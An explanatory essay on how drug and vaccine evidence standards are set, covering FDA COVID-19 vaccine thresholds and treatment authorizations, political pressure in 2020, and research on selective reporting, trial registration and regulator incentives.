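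CureVac had applied to the European regulator, so the FDA's bar did not formally apply, but it still affected how people read the result. The company's June 30 announcement led with the 53% efficacy among people aged 18 to 60, but investors and reporters could compare the overall efficacy of 48% with a bar they already knew. CureVac withdrew its European application that October. By then Europe had much better vaccines, so even a result of 52% might not have saved it.

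The trial also shows that vaccines can face the same fixed bar under different conditions. Almost none of the infections that CureVac sequenced involved the original strain of the virus, which was still common when Pfizer and Moderna collected their cases. The variants probably explain some of the gap between 48% and 95%. The product may also explain part of it, since CureVac used a lower dose and, unlike the other two companies, did not chemically modify its mRNA.

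In Brazil, the trouble was with the reported efficacy figure. The Butantan Institute, a public research center in São Paulo, was testing CoronaVac, made by the Chinese company Sinovac, on health workers. In December 2020 it announced that efficacy was above 50%, the minimum set by Brazil's regulator, but withheld the exact figure at Sinovac's request. On January 7 it reported 78%. Scientists asked for the full data, and on January 12 it reported a second figure, 50.4%.

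Both figures came from the same trial. The 78% counted only people who had needed medical care, while the 50.4% also counted those with very mild symptoms. Of the 252 cases in the wider count, 85 were in the vaccine group and 167 in the placebo group. If the two groups are treated as equal in size, efficacy was 49.1%, so whether CoronaVac met the threshold depended on how the analysts adjusted for follow-up. Brazil's regulator authorized the vaccine five days after the 50.4% figure was announced.

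Having a public number did some good here. Because everyone knew the minimum was 50%, people asked how far above it "above 50%" was, and the institute had to answer. But a sponsor can also build its publicity around a number, and 50% means little unless the regulator also says which cases count. The FDA left the primary endpoint to sponsors, and they counted cases differently. Pfizer counted anyone with a positive test and one listed symptom, while Moderna required two symptoms, or one if it was respiratory. Oloo, in *A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial*, found that the Moderna, Janssen and Pfizer protocols each included a second case definition, which made comparison easier.

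CoronaVac proved more useful than its headline efficacy figure suggested. When Chile gave it to millions of people, researchers there estimated that it prevented about 66% of COVID-19 cases and 88% of hospital admissions. A bar of 60% efficacy against symptomatic disease would have ruled it out on the headline figure.

### The target, the money and the virus

Money explains much of the speed. The US government pledged more than $10 billion to half a dozen vaccine makers, by BioPharma Dive's count, which let them build factories and make doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Pfizer took no direct development funding, as *Targeting COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Minority Populations in the US* points out, and joined the program as a supplier. But the FDA's decision was worth a lot to Pfizer, partly because the government had ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable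 only if the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine.

High infection rates explain most of the rest. Moderna had expected to wait about five months for 53 cases, eight for 106 and ten for 151, which would have put its final analysis in late May 2021. Instead, it had 196 cases by late November, after four months. In Pfizer's trial, people on placebo fell ill at a rate of about 7.3% a year, more than five times what the company had assumed. Cases accumulate more slowly when a vaccine works very well, because fewer occur in the vaccine group. With the assumed infection rate and 95% efficacy, Pfizer would have needed about eight months to reach 164 cases.

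The technology decided the size of the result. CureVac had a known target, public funding and plenty of infections, and still fell short.

The efficacy target had a smaller effect, and one that was harder to see. These vaccines worked so well that a trial that only had to rule out zero efficacy would have reached the same verdict with a third of the cases. The target was meant to guard against a weaker vaccine, which might have shown 35% efficacy in October, when the government was eager to use it. No such candidate came up for an American decision in 2020, so we can't tell from the trials how much harm the target prevented. It added little delay, because infections were so common that the extra cases took little time to collect, and by November the companies were waiting for enough safety follow-up time to pass.

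### Did the wait cost lives?

Some critics, including the economist Alex Tabarrok, argued throughout the pandemic that regulators considered the harm from approving a bad vaccine but ignored the harm from approving a good one late. Thousands of Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 that winter. If a vaccine was known to be more than 90% effective on November 9, people died because of each further day of waiting.

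In its trial, Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 69 cases per 1,000 people per year. As a rough estimate, protecting a million people 11 days earlier would have prevented about 2,100 cases, or 21 deaths if 1% of cases were fatal. If the whole campaign had run 11 days earlier and reached 100 million people, it would have saved about 2,100 more lives. If Pfizer could otherwise have filed in late October, four weeks sooner, the number would be about 5,300.

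These figures probably err in both directions. They leave out onward infection and the winter surge, and the first people in line were old and frail, with a risk of death much higher than 1%. But they also assume that the doses existed. The first US shipment in December was about 2.9 million doses, and starting earlier would not have sped up production. The two-month rule was also not the only source of delay. Britain authorized the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA did, so the agency's own review accounted for some of the delay.

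In hindsight, safety is not the best argument for the wait, though defenders usually start with it. Two months of follow-up revealed no serious problem with either vaccine. Doctors linked mRNA vaccines to rare heart inflammation only after millions of people had been vaccinated, and a trial of this size would probably have missed it at two months or at six. But the FDA could not have known in advance that the extra follow-up would reveal no serious problem, and it had reason to worry about enhanced disease and fading protection.

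The argument about lost evidence is stronger. Once a vaccine is available, volunteers on placebo want it, and it becomes hard to refuse them. Pfizer had planned to follow both groups for two years, but by December its researchers were writing that they could not keep people on placebo that long. The FDA therefore had to learn most of what it wanted from a randomized comparison before it authorized a vaccine.

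The delay could also have led more people to accept the vaccine by increasing trust. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative on the October committee, told the FDA that "lack of trust means no success." Waiting 11 days takes 11 days of protection from each vaccinated person, while persuading one more person to accept a vaccine that lasts a year adds 365. The wait would therefore make up for the lost protection if it raised the number of people vaccinated by about 3%, or by about 8% if the true delay was four weeks.

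That is not an unreasonable amount to hope for. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in late November. But the November survey came after both companies had announced efficacy above 90%, which probably impressed people more than the length of the follow-up did.

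## How firm did the FDA's standards prove under pressure?

The FDA chose to give vaccine makers a numerical target. But for treatments, it mostly relied on the emergency law's much vaguer "may be effective" test. Between March and August 2020, it authorized two treatments on far weaker evidence than it would accept for a vaccine.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 19, 2020, President Trump said it "could be a game changer" for COVID-19. Nine days later BARDA asked the FDA to authorize hydroxychloroquine and the closely related drug chloroquine for emergency use, and the FDA did so the same day.

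In a later memo, the FDA listed the evidence it had in March. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory tests. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement over an unspecified control group, and in a French survey of 20 patients, virus levels fell faster than in a non-randomized comparison group. Doctors already knew the drugs' side effects from other uses. None of this evidence came from a randomized trial showing that patients lived longer or recovered sooner, but the agency thought that less virus would probably mean healthier patients. It limited the authorization to hospitalized patients who could not join a trial.

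The FDA also told doctors to report how their patients fared. By late May the government had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine and had outcomes for 1,763 patients. Almost a third of them had died, but without a comparison group, no one could tell from that figure whether the drug had helped or harmed them.

RECOVERY, a British trial run by Oxford University, randomly assigned 1,542 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the first group and 23.5% of the second had died. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 0.98 to 1.26, so the largest reduction in risk it included was 2%. The investigators announced the result on June 5, and the FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, 79 days after issuing it.

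By then FDA reviewers had also rechecked the laboratory argument. Earlier papers had predicted that the drug would build up in the lungs to levels that could stop the virus. The reviewers thought those papers had compared the wrong concentrations and that the authorized doses were too low to have an antiviral effect. At least part of the March case for the drug was therefore weak from the start.

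Some White House officials wanted the authorization back. The House's Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which investigated the government's pandemic response, published emails about this in 2022. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer working for the trade adviser Peter Navarro, drafted a new request and passed it to the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group, which submitted it on July 6. The FDA refused it in August. The legal test was as vague as in March, but the agency could now cite a large randomized trial.

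### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. In April 2020 the FDA and the Mayo Clinic started a program, with no untreated group, to give it to hospital patients with COVID-19. By mid-August more than 90,000 people had enrolled. Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner, later said the agency had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials.

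Analysts therefore compared patients who happened to receive plasma rich in antibodies with patients whose plasma had few. FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* (2020) gives the results:

- Among all patients, there was no difference in survival after seven days.
- Among patients not on ventilators, 11% died with high-antibody plasma and 14% with low-antibody plasma.
- Among patients under 80 who were not on ventilators and got plasma within three days of diagnosis, 6.3% died with high-antibody plasma and 11.3% with low-antibody plasma.

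Analysts had picked out the last group after the fact, which makes a chance finding more likely. Two randomized trials, in China and the Netherlands, had stopped early after enrolling 189 patients in total, and neither showed a clear benefit. The FDA's reviewer concluded that plasma met the "may be effective" standard but added that only randomized trials could settle the question. The authorization also covered low-antibody plasma, although the main evidence for plasma was that patients who got the low-antibody kind had died more often than those who got plasma with more antibodies.

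The agency had expected to authorize plasma around the second week of August, but held off to gather more data after Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and others questioned the evidence. Trump reportedly wanted a decision by August 21, before the Republican convention. On August 22 he accused the FDA of stalling, and on August 23, the day before the convention, the FDA issued the authorization. "We broke the logjam," Trump said, though Hahn denied any pressure, according to Hoffman and Fox (2020), in *FDA commissioner defends authorization of convalescent plasma*. Politics may have affected the timing more than the decision itself, because Pink Sheet's *Email Trove From US FDA Shows Peter Marks As Champion For Plasma* reports that Marks, the agency's vaccine chief, had backed the plan.

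At the White House that evening, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with COVID-19. The 35% was the relative difference in deaths between patients given high- and low-antibody plasma in a favorable subgroup. In the memorandum's figures for such patients, the absolute difference was 5 deaths per 100. Only about 11 in 100 of the low-antibody patients died within a week, so even a perfect cure could not have saved 35. *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (Reichmann and Perrone, 2020) reports that Hahn apologized the next day and called the criticism "entirely justified."

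On September 1, NIH's COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel (2020) found too little data to recommend for or against plasma. That did not contradict the FDA, since a treatment can meet the "may be effective" standard while nobody knows whether it works. RECOVERY later tested plasma on more than 11,000 hospital patients, and 24% died whether or not they received it. The FDA restricted the authorization to high-antibody plasma in February 2021 and to patients with weakened immune systems that December. It licensed plasma for those patients in 2024.

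Marks later defended a flexible standard for treatments, saying the bar "can be somewhat variable," according to Pink Sheet's *Sliding Scale*. His view has some merit, because a dying patient with no alternative can reasonably accept more uncertainty than a healthy person offered a vaccine. But as with vaccines, authorizing a treatment early can make it harder to run the trials that would show whether it works.

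### Why nine competitors wanted a bar

On September 8, 2020, the heads of nine vaccine developers promised to apply for approval or an EUA only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Mezher (2020), in *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*, notes that both treatment authorizations had added to fears that the FDA would give in to Trump on vaccines.

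The companies had reason to restrict themselves because they needed healthy people to accept an injection. FDA authorization would be less useful to them if the public thought the president had dictated it. The pledge's stated purpose, in the copy published by BioNTech, is public confidence.

Competition was probably another reason. Fierce Biotech's *COVID-19 vaccine CEOs vow to wait for phase 3 data before filing* describes the danger that one company might win an EUA with less evidence than the FDA's guidance called for, and so damage trust in vaccines generally. A rival that had waited for better data would then lose early sales and face the same backlash. If every company had to meet the same standard, waiting was much less of a disadvantage. Companies that expected their vaccines to do well had even less to lose from a strict standard.

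The pledge itself set a loose standard. Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Translational Institute complained that companies could still apply before their trials were complete. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School pointed out that it did not say what kind of phase 3 trial would count or what its endpoints should be. The companies left those details to regulators, and Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* refers to the FDA's "clear guidance." The White House was holding up the next part of that guidance that same month.

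### The fight over two months

Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the FDA had informally told companies over the summer, while they were designing their phase 3 trials, to expect a median of two months' follow-up. In September the agency sent the formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance. It was becoming clear that the follow-up requirement would push any authorization past the November 3 election.

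Officials in both places objected to the two months. The FDA had hoped to publish the guidance on September 23. That day Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, reportedly told Hahn that the White House would not sign off on it, and in the evening Trump called it "a political move." On September 29 Marks warned Hahn that the uncertainty was causing more trouble than a decision either way would. A trade group representing vaccine makers also wrote to the administration asking it to release the guidance, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*.

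WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports that on October 5 a senior official confirmed the block to the Associated Press and said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month requirement. The next morning the FDA posted its briefing papers for the advisory committee meeting on October 22. An appendix summarized the FDA's advice to companies, including the two-month requirement. Hahn had told the White House that the papers were coming but had not asked for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the guidance was cleared, and the FDA published it. Trump tweeted that it was "just another political hit job!"

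The White House could delay the formal guidance, but the companies already knew what it said. "The companies know what we're expecting," Marks had said the week before. Newspapers had also reported the two-month figure in September, so a change to one month would have been obvious. When officials asked for revisions, Hahn objected that any changes "would be obviously reported" and would further reduce confidence in vaccines. A vague standard lacks this protection, since the FDA could authorize plasma without anyone changing the words "may be effective."

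Still, the outcome depended on officials being willing to resist, and the president could have replaced Hahn. On December 11, with Pfizer's application pending, Meadows made a remark on the phone that Hahn thought might be about his job. Press reports said that Meadows had demanded Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine that day. The FDA did authorize it that day, but Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency had decided to go ahead, so any threat can have made little difference to the timing. The agency would have found it much harder to hold firm if the vaccine's efficacy had been 45%.

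The FDA was an external arbiter for Pfizer, but much less so for the government. The requests to authorize hydroxychloroquine and plasma both came from offices of the health department, which the FDA is part of. Hahn later said the government should seriously consider making the agency independent of the department.

### How the bar moved later

In early 2022 the FDA wavered. The previous December, Pfizer and BioNTech had announced that two small doses of their vaccine failed to produce antibody levels in children aged 2 to 4 comparable to those in people aged 16 to 25, as the trial required. The companies decided to test a third dose. But the Omicron variant was putting many young children in the hospital, and the FDA asked the companies to apply for authorization of two doses anyway. They began applying on February 1. Ten days later the agency postponed the advisory committee meeting on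 the application to wait for data on the third dose.

That May, Marks told members of Congress that the FDA would not hold back a vaccine for young children just because it was less than 50% effective, if it worked about as well against Omicron as the adult vaccines did. In June the agency authorized three doses of Pfizer's vaccine and two of Moderna's. The table compares the two vaccines' results with the FDA's 2020 figures.

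| Vaccine and age group | Estimated efficacy | Lower bound (95%) | Clears both 2020 figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, 6 months to 4 years | 80% | 14% | No |
| Moderna, 6 to 23 months | 51% | 21% | No |
| Moderna, 2 to 5 years | 37% | 13% | No |

Pfizer's 80% efficacy estimate rested on just 10 cases. The FDA could reasonably say that it relied mainly on antibody levels and that the adult vaccines had also become less effective against Omicron. But a parent who remembered the 50% minimum might well have wondered whether it still applied.

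In October 2023, the FDA replaced its 50% minimum for vaccine efficacy with a call for "appropriately justified" estimates. Gingery (2023), in *US FDA Removes Minimum Efficacy Bar For COVID-19 Vaccines*, links the change to the end of the public health emergency. By then companies were mostly updating vaccines they already sold, and the FDA was accepting evidence of an immune response for those updates, so the minimum had little practical use.

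In May 2025 the FDA raised its evidence standard for approving COVID-19 vaccines for people under 65 with no risk factor for severe disease. Vinay Prasad, the new head of the center that Marks had run, announced that the agency would want randomized, placebo-controlled trials for this group. Immune-response data would still be enough for everyone else. *FDA unveils new COVID-19 framework, restricting shots to elderly and high-risk people* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes Prasad as saying that there was no "gold standard science" to support repeated boosters for people at low risk. Prasad also argued that such trials had become feasible because so few people were now getting boosters.

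Paul Offit, a pediatrician on the FDA's advisory committee, thought it unethical to give volunteers a placebo when a vaccine was available. KFF's *How Could FDA's New Guidance Affect COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage in the U.S.?* (2025) says the extra cost and time of trials could discourage companies from updating their vaccines. Fewer than a quarter of American adults had received a booster the previous winter. If no company thinks a trial is worth paying for, requiring one has much the same effect as refusing approval.

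On August 27, 2025, the FDA ended the EUAs for COVID-19 vaccines and approved updated versions only for people 65 and over and younger people at higher risk. This left Pfizer's vaccine unavailable for children under 5. *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Pfizer had objected that Moderna would become the only supplier for that age group, but the FDA rejected all its arguments. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. listed placebo-controlled trials among the promises he had kept. Political pressure had shifted from accepting less evidence in 2020 to requiring more in 2025, but the companies could not set the standard themselves in either case.

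### Approval before the trial

Russia's health ministry registered the Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after tests on 76 people and before phase 3 had started. The ministry had published no minimum efficacy for the vaccine to meet. The developer, the Gamaleya Institute, belonged to the same ministry, so the decision had no real external arbiter.

Sputnik V turned out to work well. In November its backers announced 92% efficacy from 20 cases, fewer than the 32 at which Pfizer had decided not to analyze its own trial data. In February 2021 the Lancet published an interim efficacy of 91.6%, based on 16 cases among 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 among 4,902 on placebo. That result would easily have met the FDA's efficacy thresholds. But outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published data and could not get the underlying records, and neither the European Union's regulator nor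 WHO ever authorized the vaccine. In an early 2021 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62% of Russians said they did not want it. Many Russians already distrusted vaccines and the state, so the early approval can explain only part of this reluctance.

Unlike Russians, Americans had an outside judge that could refuse a developer and change its mind. The FDA did not need a numerical threshold to withdraw hydroxychloroquine or to refuse the request to bring it back, though it did need someone else to run a proper trial. Setting a numerical threshold early did let companies know what to plan for, reduce the advantage of filing first with weak data, and make it hard for the White House to weaken the standard unnoticed. The FDA could still set the threshold aside, as it did for young children.

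A similar numerical threshold for treatments, such as a minimum reduction in deaths in a randomized trial, would have prevented the authorization of both hydroxychloroquine and plasma in 2020. It might also have led more hospitals to run trials. But it would have delayed any treatment that did work, and even a few weeks could have been too long for patients already in the hospital.

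## Why does it matter who sets the bar?

A company that judges its own evidence can approve a bad product without lying, just by making a few reasonable choices after seeing the results. Analysts of convalescent plasma made such a choice when they picked out the patients who seemed to benefit most. Medicine has a long record of such choices, partly because until 1962 American drug companies could mostly decide for themselves whether their products worked.

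### How honest people pass a bad product

Suppose a company has a heart drug that does nothing, and a test that a useless drug passes 5% of the time. The staff could count strokes or heart attacks, measure at six months or at a year, and include or leave out patients who stopped taking their pills. If they try five independent analyses and accept any that passes, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be between 5% and 23%.

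People can favor a flattering result without meaning to, because they tend to check a disappointing result for mistakes and accept a pleasing one. A team that repeats every failed test once, but never repeats a pass, raises its false-pass rate from 5% to almost 10%.

Statisticians can correct for this by making each reading harder to pass. With five readings, an error rate of 1% for each keeps the total error rate just under 5%. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that the right correction depends on how much extra tests cost. If each test requires a new trial, the expense already discourages a company from testing repeatedly until something passes, but rereading old data is almost free. The correction works only if someone knows how many readings the company tried.

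A company can also lower the bar without changing how it reads the evidence. Say it planned to require an effect at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which a useless drug achieves 2.5% of the time. The result comes in at 1.5, and the staff find good arguments for a cutoff of 1.28, which a useless drug reaches 10% of the time. They may be right, since people write bad standards and learn from using them. But hardly anyone reopens a standard that their product has just met, so the corrections mostly lower the bar.

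How thoroughly a company tests a drug can depend on which result it wants. A company that wants to prove its drug works needs a big, careful trial, because a small one will probably miss the effect. A small trial is also more likely to miss serious side effects, which is convenient for a company that hopes to find none. If a drug causes seizures in 1 of every 100 people, a company that tests it on 50 people has a 61% chance of seeing none. With 500 people, the chance is below 1%. The people who chose 50 may sincerely have thought it was enough, and seeing no seizures gives them no reason to reconsider.

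Non-inferiority trials have the same weakness, because careless work tends to blur real differences. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 15 of 17 very large non-inferiority trials succeeded, while only 33 of all 120 very large trials in the analysis found the new treatment significantly better on the main outcome. This gap is weak evidence of lax testing, since a treatment that is no better than the old one can still pass a non-inferiority trial.

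Companies and researchers can leave unfavorable results unpublished. If a company runs five trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% error rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one succeeds, and a reader who sees only that one can't tell that the others failed. The reasons for not publishing may be innocent, since a failed trial can look flawed or dull and journals prefer successes. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem in 1979. In his worst case, journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% are in file drawers.

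### When a useless drug is worth testing

The bar also affects which products companies bring forward. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat an application for approval as a bet. In their model the company knows whether its drug works, while the regulator has only the trial to go on. A company with a useless drug will still apply if:

chance of a false pass × payoff from approval > cost of the trial

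If a trial costs $50 million and the payoff is $1 billion, the bet breaks even at an error rate of 5% (50 ÷ 1,000).

| Error rate | Average payoff from a useless drug | After paying for the trial | Worth applying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $25 million | −$25 million | No |
| 5% | $50 million | $0 | Break-even |
| 10% | $100 million | +$50 million | Yes |
| 2.5%, but the company picks the best of five independent readings (11.9%) | $119 million | +$69 million | Yes |

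A 2.5% bar deters a company from betting on a useless drug only if the company can't choose how to interpret its own trial. If it can choose among even three independent interpretations, the bet becomes profitable.

The effect on which drugs reach patients can be large. Bates and colleagues give an example with 20 useless drugs for every effective one, in which a useless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80%. If companies can expect to profit from testing useless drugs, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. Otherwise, companies don't test them, and every approved drug works.

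Tetenov (2016) showed in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that a regulator can screen out companies with bad products by committing to a test whose false-positive rate equals the trial's cost divided by the payoff from approval. For an average phase 3 trial, Tetenov put that ratio at about 15%. The usual 2.5% would then be much stricter than deterrence requires, and a stricter test can also deter companies whose drugs work. If such a drug would earn $60 million and has an 80% chance of passing, the company can expect $48 million, so it won't spend $50 million on a trial.

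Very profitable drugs need a much stricter bar. With the same $50 million trial and a payoff of $10 billion, the break-even error rate is 0.5%. Bates and colleagues compared simplified versions of the FDA's rules using these figures. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a useless one gets through about 0.06% of the time, so testing it loses money on average. If one success out of two is enough, a useless drug gets through 4.9% of the time and brings in an average profit of $444 million. They say the FDA is usually stricter than this, but not always.

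Others have argued for looser standards by weighing the harm of a bad drug against the harm of going without a good one. One such analysis recommended error rates from 1% to 30%, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this analysis assumes the supply of drugs is fixed. At a 30% error rate, the bet in the table would earn a company with a useless drug $250 million on average, so companies would submit more useless drugs.

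Bates and colleagues also show how a regulator could replace a single pass mark with a cap on a company's earnings from a drug that rises as the evidence gets stronger. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the drug does not work. If the cap is the trial's cost times the e-value, a useless drug earns back no more than the cost of its trial on average, so a company can't expect to profit from testing it. They prove that when a regulator has no idea how many useless drugs companies hold, only contracts that make useless drugs unprofitable protect it in the worst case. Offered a choice of such contracts, a company that knows its drug works would pick a pass-or-fail test with an error rate equal to the trial's cost divided by the maximum payoff, which is Tetenov's rule again. The scheme is still theoretical because the FDA doesn't cap earnings.

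The weakest assumption is that companies know whether their drugs work. Most are probably unsure and hopeful. Suppose a company honestly gives its drug a 10% chance of working. If effective drugs pass 80% of the time and useless ones 2.5%, its overall chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.025, or 10.25%. The trial is worth running, and about 22% of such drugs that pass will be useless. If useless drugs pass 10% of the time instead, that share rises to about 53%. So a loose bar does harm even when companies are honest about their drugs' chances. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) surveys later work, including a model in which the company is unsure about its product and learns as it tests.

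### What outside reviewers found

From 1938, US law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but generally not that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts how this changed after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug because the evidence was inadequate, despite heavy pressure from the company. In October 1962, Congress required companies to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies and wait for the FDA's decision.

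The law also called for a review of the drugs already approved on safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on the market. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, an independent scientific body, to do the first part of the review. The Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists on 30 panels judged each claim for each drug separately, using evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and medical journals. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After more data, new trials and many legal fights, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

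That figure is large, but it may overstate how many of the drugs were useless. Their makers had never had to run the kind of trial that the new law required, so a drug could fail the review because nobody had tested it well. The review also had no comparison group of similar drugs that an outside judge had screened from the start. Judging drugs after they are on sale is also slow. By 1984, 22 years after the law, the review was still 98% complete.

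Antidepressants allow a cleaner comparison because FDA reviews can be checked against journal articles on the same trials. Companies must register with the FDA any trial they plan to use in an application and state in advance how they will analyze it. They then submit the results and raw data, which FDA statisticians can reanalyze. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, which covered 12 approved antidepressants and 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

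| FDA's judgment | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. In 11 of the trials that the journals presented as positive, the drug had not done significantly better on the main outcome the researchers had originally chosen. Nine of those articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

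Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies, researchers or journal editors were responsible for the selective reporting. They studied only antidepressants, which did better than a placebo on average even in the FDA's data. So selective reporting exaggerated the drugs' benefit but did not account for all of it.

The gap has since narrowed. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles agreed with the FDA on 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. By then US law required companies to report many trial results publicly, which may have helped, but 30 trials are too few to be sure.

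### Does it help to name the outcome first?

Researchers can commit themselves without an outside judge by stating publicly, before they have results, which outcome will count. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart trials from before and after this became normal. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all 55 trials, which tested drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing.

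Registration may not explain the whole drop, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which left less for a new drug to add. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. Unpublished failed trials can't easily explain the drop either, because researchers publish nearly all trials this large.

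Their best evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterward, almost half of the trials might have reported a success.

Registration only helps if someone compares the article with the plan. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. The team did not object to changes that researchers declared.

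The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although both were publicly listed as endorsing the reporting standard that COMPare applied. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to follow that standard, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

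Editors at a third journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that a plan made in advance "is not an altar at which to worship." Some plans do turn out to be bad, but researchers can change a bad plan and report that they changed it.

The figure of 58 trials probably overstates the problem, because it counts a missing minor outcome the same as a switched primary one. Only 13 trials left a planned primary outcome unreported or reported it only as a non-primary outcome. COMPare also did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies on that question, in which switching favored significant results in about half the trials. The journals' response is more informative than the count, because they had public standards and outsiders gave them the evidence, but nobody could make them act on it.

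### When the outside judge fails

In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. According to *Congressional Report Exposes Flaws in Alzheimer's Drug Approval, Demands Reform*, Biogen had canceled its trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis found that the drug was unlikely to slow patients' decline. Further analysis found a statistically significant benefit in one trial but not the other.

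In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers about aducanumab. None of the 11 recommended approval; ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statisticians were also worried about the inconsistent data. But the FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021 (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022). It used the accelerated route, which allows approval based on an indirect sign of benefit. Here, the sign was that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain.

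Alzheimer's News Today's *Congress Asks FDA for More Information on Aduhelm Approval* reports that the FDA had told its advisers it was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy." Three advisers resigned, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history."

The FDA accepted one success out of two trials and changed the basis for approval after seeing the results, much as a company might have done with its own drug. The money at stake was also large enough to make a weak standard dangerous. At Biogen's price of $56,000 a year, 100,000 patients would bring in $5.6 billion annually.

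The House investigation found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen. NeurologyLive reports at least 115 meetings, calls and emails between the two in 12 months, and at least 66 contacts that the FDA did not properly record. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers. According to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022), the document did not adequately convey the disagreement inside the agency. The FDA said that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and had begun making changes in line with the committee's recommendations.

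People often call this regulatory capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. But FDA officials may have sincerely believed in the drug, and patients with a fatal disease had few other options. Outsiders can find it hard to tell capture from sincere judgment. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show how a regulator could favor large companies without being controlled by them.

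Deadlines put pressure on the FDA too. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes research by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, which found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although they had not looked riskier beforehand. The researchers blamed the fee law. Political pressure can also distort decisions, as it did with the COVID-19 treatments in 2020.

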